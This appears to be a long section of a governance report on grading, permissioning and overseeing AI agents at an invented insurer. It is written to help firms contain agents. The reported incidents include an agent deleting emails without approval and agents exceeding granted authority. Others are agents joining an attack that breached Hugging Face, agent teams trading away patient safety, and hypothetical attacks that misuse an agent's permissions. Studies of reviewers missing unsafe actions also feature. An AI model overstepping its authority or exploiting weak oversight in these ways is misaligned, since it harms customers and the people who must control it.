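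A scale can easily confuse autonomy with sensitivity. *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores autonomy and impact separately, but its examples of impact also depend on human involvement. A system that makes recommendations to a person with consequential authority scores 5 out of 10 for impact, while one that writes directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation scores 10. Adding a human approver could therefore lower both scores, and a recommendation to refuse a household's claim might get a middling impact score however much the household stood to lose.

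The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is more cautious. A department must assess a system that recommends approving or denying benefits, even if an officer makes the final decision, and one that only summarises a client's information for an officer deciding eligibility. By that logic, Agent A's notes would belong at grade 3 as soon as assessors used them to decide whether to refuse claims.

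Requiring approval for an agent's actions protects least when the harm is permanent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which neither reviewing actions nor being able to undo them can substitute for preventing irreversible harm. Reviewers miss some errors, and an undo function can't reverse permanent harm. A firm can rule out such harm only by removing the agent's power to cause it.

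### Volume and chains of small actions

Harm can also build up from decisions that each deserve a low grade. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a simulation of a firm with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and the firm could tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a day. When a price rise prompted all the agents to buy at once, every order was within its own limit, but the firm exceeded its daily limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times that limit on average. The firm stayed within the limit with ten agents but reached 48 times the limit with a thousand. An attacker could also get a $1.5 million transfer past the individual checks by splitting it into small ones.

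The proposed remedy is a shared running total that the software checks before each action. In the simulation, this kept the firm within its limit at every size. An automatic stop that waited for actual losses to reach the limit did worse, especially when losses took time to show up, because by then the agents had placed more orders. However, the running total let through only 14% of the sudden rush of orders, and a real firm might have wanted some of the rest. It also depends on correctly estimating the likely loss from each kind of action, which Mohammadi and Bindschaedler treat as the main unsolved problem.

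Agent B has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Its refunds are at grade 2 because each is small, but one fault could misdirect a whole week of them. If refunds normally came to A$90,000 a week, the insurer could hold any further refunds for staff once the total passed A$120,000, and record that grade 2 depends on this cap. For Agent C, the insurer should keep a total for each claim and each tradesperson as well as for the week. Otherwise a plumber could split an A$12,000 bill into three invoices of A$4,000.

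Chains of different actions are harder to catch, because each step may look harmless. An agent might update a customer's bank details, reopen an old claim and pay a small balance. Someone grading the steps one by one could give each a low grade, even though the steps can be combined to steal money.

Anthropic used its own model to score 998,481 actions by agents for risk and autonomy. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%, a figure the company treats as an upper bound. Anthropic could not link the actions into longer sequences, so the results don't show what the actions did in combination. The company also warns that its averages can obscure the riskiest uses.

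The insurer should therefore grade the whole job, from request to result. The grade should be at least that of the most serious step, and higher if the steps together can do more damage than any one of them alone. Liu and colleagues apply a similar rule to groups of agents, giving each group the highest tier of any member.

A job can also become riskier while an agent is working on it. *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that moves a task to a stricter tier if the task was rated as light and the agent chooses a tool that can change records, or if the work spreads to several entities. Only the program that assigns tasks can lower the tier again, and the agent can't certify that its own risk has fallen.

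### When to grade again

A grade describes an agent as it was when it was graded. Under the Government of Canada's guide, a department needs a new assessment if it upgrades a system's analytical capabilities, applies it to a different group of clients or uses it for another service. Routine maintenance, security patches and minor retraining don't require one. Departments may also review a system more often if it handles high volumes. The insurer should also reassess an agent when it gives the agent new tools or higher limits, or removes an approval step.

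It is less clear whether a new language model calls for a new grade. The grade depends on what Agent C is allowed to do and whom it could harm, and changing the model alters neither. But a stronger model may use the agent's existing access in unexpected ways, so the insurer should at least check that the reasons behind the grade still hold, and test the new version separately.

### Will firms grade themselves leniently?

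A manager with a deadline may deliberately grade an agent too low, because a higher grade means more reviewers, more records and slower releases. Grades can also be wrong when nobody has anything to gain. Liu and colleagues, who acknowledge that scoring is subjective, give a typical payments-and-claims agent 1 for its authority to act. In their rubric a 1 means read-only or advisory, but they describe these agents as executing payments. Full authority to execute transactions scores 3, and that change alone would move the agent from the middle tier to the highest.

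The Canadian tool is somewhat lenient, because a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must select the lowest-scoring option. When the Treasury Board Secretariat consulted on the directive behind the tool, stakeholders asked for stronger oversight and better assessments. Developers are selective when they can choose what to publish. Staufer and colleagues studied 30 agents and found capability benchmarks for 9, but no internal safety results for 25.

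The best available reply is to leave the firm less to judge and have someone else check the rest. An auditor can confirm from the software whether a payment waits for approval. The insurer can fix some sensitivity ratings in advance, for example by putting every refused claim at level 3, and use the higher rating whenever the answer is unknown. Under *Recursive Governance*, the business owner sets the impact score and the chief risk officer or a delegate must countersign it. Canadian departments must publish their results, so outsiders can challenge them. Feng and colleagues would have an outside body test each agent and certify the highest level of autonomy it may have, but this is still a proposal.

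This answers only part of the objection. A chief risk officer works for the same firm and may know less about agents than the team that built them. But a firm without grades still makes the same judgements, and outsiders cannot see them. A regulator or court can compare a written grade with what the agent did. A low grade also does not reduce any legal duty. If the insurer put refused claims at grade 1, it would still have to handle them efficiently, honestly and fairly, and its own records would show who had agreed to the grade.

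## Naming who answers for an agent and limiting what it may do

Once the insurer has graded its agents, it needs to name a person to answer for each one and list precisely what that agent may do. An owner who can't change an agent's permissions has little control over it, and permissions tend to pile up when nobody is responsible for cutting them back.

### Who should own an agent

The most detailed Australian advice on ownership is Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), which is voluntary guidance for New South Wales government agencies. It gives each agent one accountable owner, from the business side if the agent deals with customers or business processes, and from IT if it runs computer systems. An agent that does both, or works with other agents, has a primary accountable owner (usually from the business), a secondary responsible owner (usually from IT) and a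 system owner who oversees the whole workflow.

The Australian Government's June addendum for federal agencies is worded more strictly. Under its criterion AGT.1.1, agencies "must" assign human accountability for decisions that result from agentic AI. Suggested ways to do this include naming a human even when agents decide by themselves over several steps, and keeping records that trace accountability back to what the agents did. Agencies may also need to settle who answers for data exchanged with outside systems. The criterion doesn't specify how senior the named human should be or which part of the agency they should come from.

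The nearest equivalent for firms is the Governance Institute of Australia's *Governance in the age of agentic AI*, a white paper whose sponsors include a law firm and a governance software company. IDM's *Directors Cannot Rely On Automation as a Legal Defence* lists the white paper's five priorities: an owner for every agent, substantive human review, defined limits on agents' actions, decisions that someone can audit and explain, and training so that staff keep up. The white paper also urges boards to treat an agent as a delegation of authority rather than a technology purchase. This is useful because most firms already have a schedule of delegations that sets approval limits, for example A$200 for a clerk and A$50,000 for a manager.

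All three documents call for a person to own each agent, but the New South Wales roles are the easiest to copy. The insurer makes its head of customer service accountable for Agent B and names the manager of its payment systems as the second owner. The head of claims answers for Agent C, which fits that executive's existing duties under the Financial Accountability Regime. The insurer doesn't need a system owner yet, because the three agents don't pass work to each other.

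### The power and time to stop it

An owner needs the power to switch an agent off without asking permission, lower its limits and refuse a supplier's update. A deputy needs the same power for when the owner is asleep or on leave. If Agent C paid claims evenly around the clock, it would make about 122 payments between 5 pm on Friday and 9 am on Monday, worth up to A$610,000, and appointing a deputy would cost very little by comparison.

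The person supervising an agent also needs an off switch within reach. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to wait for approval. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent began deleting emails anyway. Although Yue was highly qualified to supervise an agent, she could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

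The owner's time is easier to overlook. Digital NSW sets a default limit of three to five agents per owner, which is a sensible start, but some agents need far more attention than others. Under that limit, one person could own all three of the insurer's agents. But suppose the head of claims can spend two hours a week on Agent C, and each unusual payment takes ten minutes to examine. That is enough time for 12 payments a week. If the agent produces 40, the owner needs help or the agent needs a narrower job.

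A named owner can also become a scapegoat for other people's decisions. The insurer can guard against this by recording what the owner asked for and who refused it. If the head of claims asked for a second reviewer for Agent C in March and the finance director refused, the head of claims should not take all the blame for a failure in June.

The Governance Institute of Australia criticises what it calls a "big red button" mentality, and argues for limits that prevent an agent from acting badly. A stop button can't reverse payments that have already gone out. But a firm can also set the wrong limits, so it needs a stop button as well as limits.

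### An agent's own, limited access

The fullest official advice on permissions is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The guidance is not legally binding.

Under the guidance, each agent should have its own identity and cryptographic keys. The firm keeps a registry of approved agents, denies access to any others and regularly compares the registry with the agents actually running. This would stop Agent C from logging in as a claims manager and inheriting the manager's powers, the kind of problem APRA's review pointed to. Estonia is considering a national version. UQ SchoolsNet's *Governing Agentic AI* reports that an advisory board there agreed in June to proceed with digital identities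 for agents, to show who authorised an agent, what it may do and who remains accountable.

The next step is to give that identity only the access its job requires. The guidance gives a hypothetical example of an agent that installs software patches and can write to any file on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and tidy up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the request came from outside the IT team.

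Reading, drafting, sending, paying and deleting should be separate permissions, since each can do a different kind of damage. An agent that can only read a customer's file can't send it to the wrong address. Separate permissions also let the owner restrict an agent without shutting it down. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) reports on controls that would let a company block an agent from changing data partway through a task while it keeps reading. If the owner of Agent B suspected a fault, similar controls could stop the payments while the agent kept sorting requests.

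The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that a human approve high-impact actions before the agent takes them. The people who design or operate the system should decide which actions need approval, and the agent should never be able to change its own privileges. The guidance sets no dollar limits, so the insurer has to choose its own for each payment and for the running total.

Access should also expire. The guidance recommends using credentials that lapse when a job is complete and checking permissions again at every request. In another of its examples, a customer support agent still relies on approvals it received at start-up. An attacker takes over one of the agent's add-on components, uses those old approvals to reach customers' accounts and then moves on to agents that handle billing and refunds.

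These limits belong in the payment system and other software that the agent uses, because written instructions to the agent can fail. Yue's agent had a clear instruction to wait, but apparently lost it while condensing a large inbox to fit the model's working memory. SmarterArticles also reports an October study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority users had granted in 19.2% of cases. That figure comes from test runs and may not match a given firm's experience. If the payment system rejects any refund above A$200, the insurer doesn't have to rely on Agent B to respect the limit.

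The insurer would find it much harder to follow the guidance's advice to use agentic AI only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Agent A's drafts might qualify, and perhaps Agent B's small refunds, but Agent C's claims clearly don't. The guidance isn't entirely consistent, because it also explains how to control high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents did only minor tasks. Its conclusion is more practical and advises firms to start with low-risk tasks and expand in stages. If the insurer goes ahead with Agent C, it should at least record why it departed from the advice and who agreed.

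### An authority test for agencies and firms

In *Australia's AI plan needs an authority test for agents*, Tsipursky (2026), a consultant who helps organisations adopt AI, suggests a way for government agencies to bring these matters together. Tsipursky was responding to an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 AI agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them took part in an attack that breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attacking agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and some joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

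An insurer's refund agent is unlikely to do anything of the kind, and Tsipursky doesn't claim that every agent would. The argument is that the same model can be harmless or dangerous depending on what it can reach. Before deploying an agent, an agency should therefore document, among other things:

- which systems and data the agent can reach, with the minimum access and, where possible, credentials created for the agent;
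- what effects it can have on the outside world, with separate levels of authority for reading, recommending, drafting, sending, changing records, committing funds and doing anything irreversible;
- how long its authority lasts, so that an agent that needed a credential for twenty minutes doesn't keep it for weeks.

These questions apply to a firm's agents as well as a government's. A firm may find them easier to answer, because a company can usually change its own delegations of authority, while an agency's powers often come from legislation.

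Tsipursky's version for companies, *Enterprise AI Agents Need Authority Maps Before They Get More Tools*, has operators state which systems an agent can reach, which data it can read and which actions it can execute. They must also know which other agents it can exchange tasks with and who can revoke its access immediately. Links between agents matter because two agents with narrow permissions can do more together than either could alone. If Agent A's notes reached Agent C before a member of staff had accepted them, a false statement in a stranger's email could influence a payment, even though Agent A cannot pay anyone.

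The company version works well as an inventory, but its five questions don't cover how much an agent can do in total. An owner could answer all of them for Agent B without noticing that it could misdirect A$300,000 in a week. The questions also omit who could be harmed and what that person could do about it. A firm should add spending totals and a rule about refusals, and keep the question about expiry from the agency version.

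### Agent B's permission sheet

The insurer writes the answers on a single sheet, which the head of customer service signs. Like the insurer, the sheet is invented.

| Item | What Agent B may do |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Refund duplicate payments and overpaid premiums |
| Grade | 2, as long as the spending limits below are in force |
| Accountable person | Head of customer service; the refunds team leader is deputy |
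| Second owner | Manager of payment systems |
| Identity | Its own account and keys, which no person or other agent may use |
| Read | Refund requests, policy numbers and payment history; no claims files or hardship notes |
| Draft | Replies to customers about refunds |
| Send | Approved templates only, to the email address on file; staff send anything else |
| Pay | Up to A$200 per refund and A$200 per customer in 30 days, only to the account that made the original payment |
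| Total spending | A$25,000 a day and A$120,000 a week; further refunds wait for staff |
| Refuse | Never; it passes doubtful requests to staff within one working day |
| Change records | Mark a request as refunded; it may not change bank details, addresses or policies |
| Delete | Nothing |
| Tools | The policy database, the payment system and email, in listed versions; no web browsing |
| Other agents | It may not create agents, give them tasks or take tasks from them |
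| Expiry | Permission to pay lapses after each batch, or after 15 minutes; the whole sheet lapses after 90 days unless the owner renews it |
| Who may change this sheet | The owner and the risk team together |
| Who may stop it | The owner, the deputy or any duty supervisor, from a phone, without further approval |

Agent B usually pays A$90,000 a week, or A$18,000 on each of five working days, so the daily limit of A$25,000 leaves some room for busy days. With only the weekly limit, a fault that issued A$200 refunds could pay out A$120,000 in a day. The daily limit would stop it after 125 refunds. Requiring refunds to go to the original account also protects against fraud, because if a thief tricked the agent into making a refund, the money would normally go back to the customer.

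Tight permissions take up staff time. If 75 requests a week fell outside the limits and each took six minutes, staff would spend 7.5 hours a week on them. The refunds team will probably ask for higher limits, which may be reasonable, but raising the A$200 limit would require a new grade.

### When agents work in teams

When a firm divides one job among several agents, none of them may look after the whole job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving the same work to a single agent and to a team of nine, made up of one project manager and eight programmers. They ran the experiment with five Anthropic models, using the same model for every agent in a team.

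In the main task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 synthetic patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested each program on another 100, including 28 with sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating only 27 of the sepsis patients would still cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to save money. The researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

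The teams generally gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the sepsis detection rate of the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, which was to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An insurer that has tested one agent therefore knows rather little about how a team of the same agents would behave.

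Diffusion of responsibility seems to be part of the explanation. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice the harm or try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap on the sepsis task and 16% on the news task, though the 16% was not statistically significant. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so the analysis doesn't prove that they caused the gap.

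Telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having the agents review each other's work. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent with authority to change any part of the program. Across the five models, this combination raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. Adding only the safety lead raised it by 26 points, but the gain on the news task was less than 2 points. Results from a third set of tests, in which agents wrote consulting proposals, also favoured the combination, though the clearest came from a single older model. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Anthropic's models.

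If the insurer split Agent C into separate agents for reading, assessing and paying claims, it would be sensible for one of them to check each claim as a whole. That agent would also need a human system owner.

The experiment is not evidence that human managers behave the same way, because it had no human subjects and even the safety lead was an agent. An agent that keeps to its assigned part may be following instructions, as its developer trained it to do, while a manager who ignores a problem may be overworked, afraid of blame or sure that a colleague is dealing with it. John Darley and Bibb Latané did study people in a 1968 experiment, in which students overheard what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% reported it before it ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. But the students were strangers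 in an emergency with nobody in charge, unlike the staff of a claims department. The better reasons for naming one accountable person are that regulators expect it and that somebody has to be able to decide quickly.

### Where the firm's reach ends

The insurer can appoint a safety lead only among its own agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that the interacting agents share.

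Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them, as with the insurer's three agents. Under federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment with agreed rules. If insurers and builders set up a platform where their agents exchanged repair quotes, the insurer could suspend its own agent but would need the platform's rules to deal with a builder's agent that inflated prices. In open environments, agents meet through public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. Some failures in these environments can involve whole populations of agents, and a single firm can do little about them beyond limiting its own agents.

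The tiers help a firm decide whether to deploy an agent, since someone other than the firm may manage the controls the agent needs. The tiers are also cumulative, so an agent in an open environment still needs the precautions that apply inside the firm.

Agent B may already be closer to the open tier than the insurer intended. If a customer's personal AI assistant emails to ask for a refund, Agent B is dealing with software that the insurer didn't choose and can't inspect or control. The permission sheet still limits what Agent B can do, however persuasive the email is.

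### What to secure from suppliers

The tiers describe how agents deal with one another, so renting a model doesn't by itself move the insurer out of the first tier. But it does give the supplier control over part of every agent. The insurer can regain some control by closing the gaps that APRA found in firms' contracts, although the supplier's standard terms may not offer much.

A right to audit is probably the hardest to get, because a large developer won't open its offices to every customer. The insurer might settle for independent test reports, records of how its own agents used the model, and permission to run its own tests. It should also ask which other companies the supplier relies on. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a registry of trusted third-party components and checking that each is up to date.

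Suppliers should announce model changes early enough for the firm to test the new version, and the firm should have the right to keep the old one in the meantime. If a supplier replaced the model behind Agent C without warning and the insurer took three weeks to notice, the new version would already have made about 960 payments. With 30 days' notice, the insurer could first test the new model on old claims.

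The supplier should also report incidents promptly, including security breaches and serious faults that other customers have found. A useful clause would set a deadline in hours, because "prompt notice of material incidents" lets the supplier decide which incidents to report and how soon. The clause would also require enough detail for the insurer to decide whether to stop its agent.

Exit terms matter most when the agent does work that can't wait. If Agent C's supplier withdrew and each of the week's 400 claims took 45 minutes by hand, the insurer would need 300 hours of work, or about eight full-time staff. The contract should therefore require the supplier to continue the service for a period and to return the insurer's data, logs and settings in a form another system can read. Digital NSW also recommends using open standards and keeping essential knowledge among staff, so that an agency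 doesn't depend too much on one vendor.

None of these clauses settles who is liable when a supplier's model fails. A smaller firm may not get all of them, but it can base the agent's authority on the ones it does get. If a supplier won't give notice of model changes, the insurer could still use that supplier's model for Agent A's drafts and find another for Agent C.

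## Choosing human oversight and checking that it works

A permission limit caps how much an agent can lose, but the agent can still make wrong decisions within that limit. Agent C, whose limit is A$5,000, could pay A$3,000 for storm damage that the policy excludes. Somebody therefore has to review the decisions, and the firm has to choose whether they do so before the agent acts, while it works or afterwards.

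### Approval, live supervision and sampling

The federal addendum on agentic AI, which the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced on 4 June, defines three kinds of oversight. A human in the loop reviews inputs and outputs and makes the final decision. The agency suggests human approval before sensitive actions such as payments, entitlements and mass notifications. A human on the loop supervises a system that runs by itself, watching in real time and pausing or overriding it when needed. With the human out of the loop, the system makes decisions without any human interaction, and people review its work later through periodic audits and samples of completed actions.

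Approval can stop a mistake before it has any effect, so it is the natural choice where the harm would be irreparable. It is also the slowest and most expensive of the three.

Live supervision suits frequent actions that staff can mostly correct. Agent C makes about eight payments an hour, and examining each for ten minutes would take about 80 minutes, but one person can watch them all for odd amounts or for an account that keeps reappearing. The supervisor can do more if actions are not final immediately. If the insurer held every payment for two hours, staff could cancel any of the roughly 16 payments pending at a given moment. Live supervision is of little use for agents that act too fast for anyone to follow.

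Sampling comes too late to help customers whose cases were decided wrongly, but it costs the firm little, and a random sample lets the firm estimate the agent's error rate. Supervisors who look only at unusual cases can't estimate it, because they never see the mistakes in cases that look ordinary.

The Australian Government requires its own agencies to keep a human in or on the loop, so an agency that ran Agent B couldn't rely on sampling alone and would need a live supervisor even for A$200 refunds. The insurer has no such obligation and can reasonably decide that samples and spending limits are enough.

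### Oversight for each grade

| Grade | Main form of oversight | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The people who use the output check it, with occasional samples | Staff accept or correct Agent A's notes |
| 2 | Random samples afterwards, backed by automatic limits | Staff check 5% of Agent B's refunds |
| 3, if the agent acts alone | Live supervision with the power to pause, plus samples | A supervisor watches Agent C's payments |
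| 3, if a mistake could seriously harm someone | A person decides every case | Assessors review every refusal that Agent C recommends |
| 4 | Approval beforehand, which lowers the grade to 3 | Agent C may not refuse claims by itself |

Grade 3 needs two rows because mistakes in Agent C's payments are easier to correct than wrongful refusals. Live supervision is therefore a fair compromise for payments, but a household that is wrongly refused may give up and never come back to have the decision corrected. If a grade 2 decision already waits for approval, the firm should keep that step until test results justify removing it.

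A grade 4 agent acts alone where a mistake could do serious or permanent harm. A live supervisor may miss the mistake, and reviewing a sample of actions afterwards will catch it too late, so the firm should normally require approval before the agent acts or remove its power to take the action. The firm can make an exception where waiting does more harm than the occasional error. For example, a bank might let an agent freeze an account at 3 am while thieves are emptying it, provided that a supervisor sees the freeze at once and the customer can quickly get it lifted.

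### Older evidence on people who check machines

Human oversight depends on people noticing mistakes, and psychologists had reason to doubt that people would do so long before language models existed. They use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. This bias causes errors of commission, when someone follows bad advice, and errors of omission, when someone misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In a 1999 flight simulation, people with a reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than people with no aid.

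In the best-known application of this research to policy, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed the discretion of the official in charge, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green argued that people could not reliably do what any of these policies expected. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overruled algorithms, but typically to detain defendants whom the algorithm had recommended releasing.

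Green also objected that a human reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. Agencies and vendors can then blame the reviewer, usually a junior employee, when the system goes wrong. Green proposed instead that an agency should justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and should wait for public review and approval before using the algorithm.

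Since then, lawmakers have mostly kept human oversight and attached conditions to it, as in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act and California's rules. Neither sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so Green's main criticism still applies.

### Recent evidence on AI advice

Medicine offers the clearest measurements of human oversight, because researchers know the right diagnosis. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience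 clearly reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but did not remove it. The researchers simulated the advice, so the figures may not hold for a real product.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, but wrong advice made people less accurate than they were without AI. Whether a reviewer decides more accurately with AI than without it therefore depends partly on how often the AI is wrong.

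*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found none all used experts working on tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that many participants in the studies that found bias had no incentive to review the advice properly. Green also mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overruled many of the tool's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools but varies with the task, the interface and people's accountability.

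A claims assessor is closer to the experts than to the online workers, which is mildly encouraging. But an assessor who sees 80 recommendations a week, most of them right, has good reason to start trusting them.

### Evidence on approving an agent's actions

Approving an agent's actions may be harder than judging its advice, because the requests come often and most are harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, where people click "approve" so many times that they stop paying close attention.

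In the largest experiment, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work with its programming agent and approve or block its commands. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one harmless request. Only 13.6% of testers blocked it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it used the study to justify replacing most of these approvals with an automated check. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so an engineer at work might take more care.

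Real users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This could mean that they click without reading or that nearly all the requests are safe. The same company's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, so people do object when the decision is larger. The insurer therefore has good reason to ask staff for a few substantial decisions instead of many small ones. For example, an assessor could review Agent C's whole case for refusing a claim instead of approving each document it wants to open.

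Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the seven and spent about 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action.

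Some of the actions that the 34 people in this group allowed were harmless. Thirty allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 12 allowed the assistant to read private messages. But 12 also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

Another group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They blocked only about 40% of the seven unrequested actions, partly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the resulting requests. A firm that writes "refer to staff" in every row of a permission sheet postpones its decisions in much the same way. Yan added some participants to the rule-writing group later without random assignment, which slightly weakens the comparison.

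### What people do with agents at work

People change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data on its programming agent, newer users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

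That may be sensible, but the figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company. The developers set limits in advance, planned jobs with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. They aimed for efficient more than perfect oversight. One shortcut was to treat passing software tests as proof that the code was correct. An assessor has no such test for a cracked wall, so the developers' habits would be riskier in a claims department. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, likewise found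 that how closely people watched an agent depended on the apparent risk, how much they trusted it, how much time they had and how tired they were.

None of these studies measured trained assessors reviewing insurance claims, so the insurer can't assume its own catch rate is 13.6% or 59.6% and will have to measure it.

### What a reviewer needs

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Those means include information, time, competence and the power to refuse. Reviewers must also be able to refuse without being penalised.

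*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what information reviewers need. In one of its scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. A reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to object, because the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

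Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 unpaid volunteers one of four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half on safe requests and half on unsafe ones.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
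| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

When reviewers saw more information, they approved fewer unsafe requests, but they took longer and rejected slightly more safe ones. The arranged facts had an adjusted advantage of 7.9 percentage points over the full log, but the true difference could plausibly be zero. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

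For a recommended refusal, the insurer could show reviewers the policy clause, the claimant's photographs and the amount at stake on one screen, with links to the original documents. A fluent explanation from Agent C is a poor substitute. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research finding that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, but it takes away much of the time Agent C was meant to save, so the insurer might do it for a random 20 of the 80 refusals each week.

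Reviewers also need to know what the system is bad at. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Accountability* suggests that agencies consider what a decision-maker needs to know about an AI system's capacities and limitations. An assessor should know, for instance, that Agent C tends to mistake old water stains for long-term neglect. Assessors must also stay good at assessing claims, which is harder if they only read an agent's conclusions. The insurer could give each assessor a few claims a week to handle from the beginning.

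An insurer can promise assessors time and authority, then take both away through its targets and procedures. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, a target of six reviews an hour makes careful review impossible. If an assessor can accept a refusal with one click but needs a manager's signature to overturn it, the authority to overturn is mostly nominal. Penalties can have a similar effect. If the insurer counts it against assessors when they pay a claim that Agent C rightly recommended refusing, but not when they accept a wrong refusal, they will soon learn that accepting refusals is safer for them. The insurer should record both kinds of mistake and leave overturned recommendations out of speed targets.

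### How much work this is

Agent C recommends 80 refusals a week. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes 20 hours, or about half of one person's job. Suppose 10% of the recommendations are wrong, twice the rate in the earlier example. That makes eight wrong recommendations a week. If reviewers catch half of them, four households still lose money they were owed, rising to six if reviewers rush and catch only a quarter.

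| | Careful review | Hasty review |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Hours a week | 20 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Cost at A$60 an hour | A$1,200 | A$400 |
| Wrongful refusals caught | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Wrongful refusals that pass | 4 | 6 |

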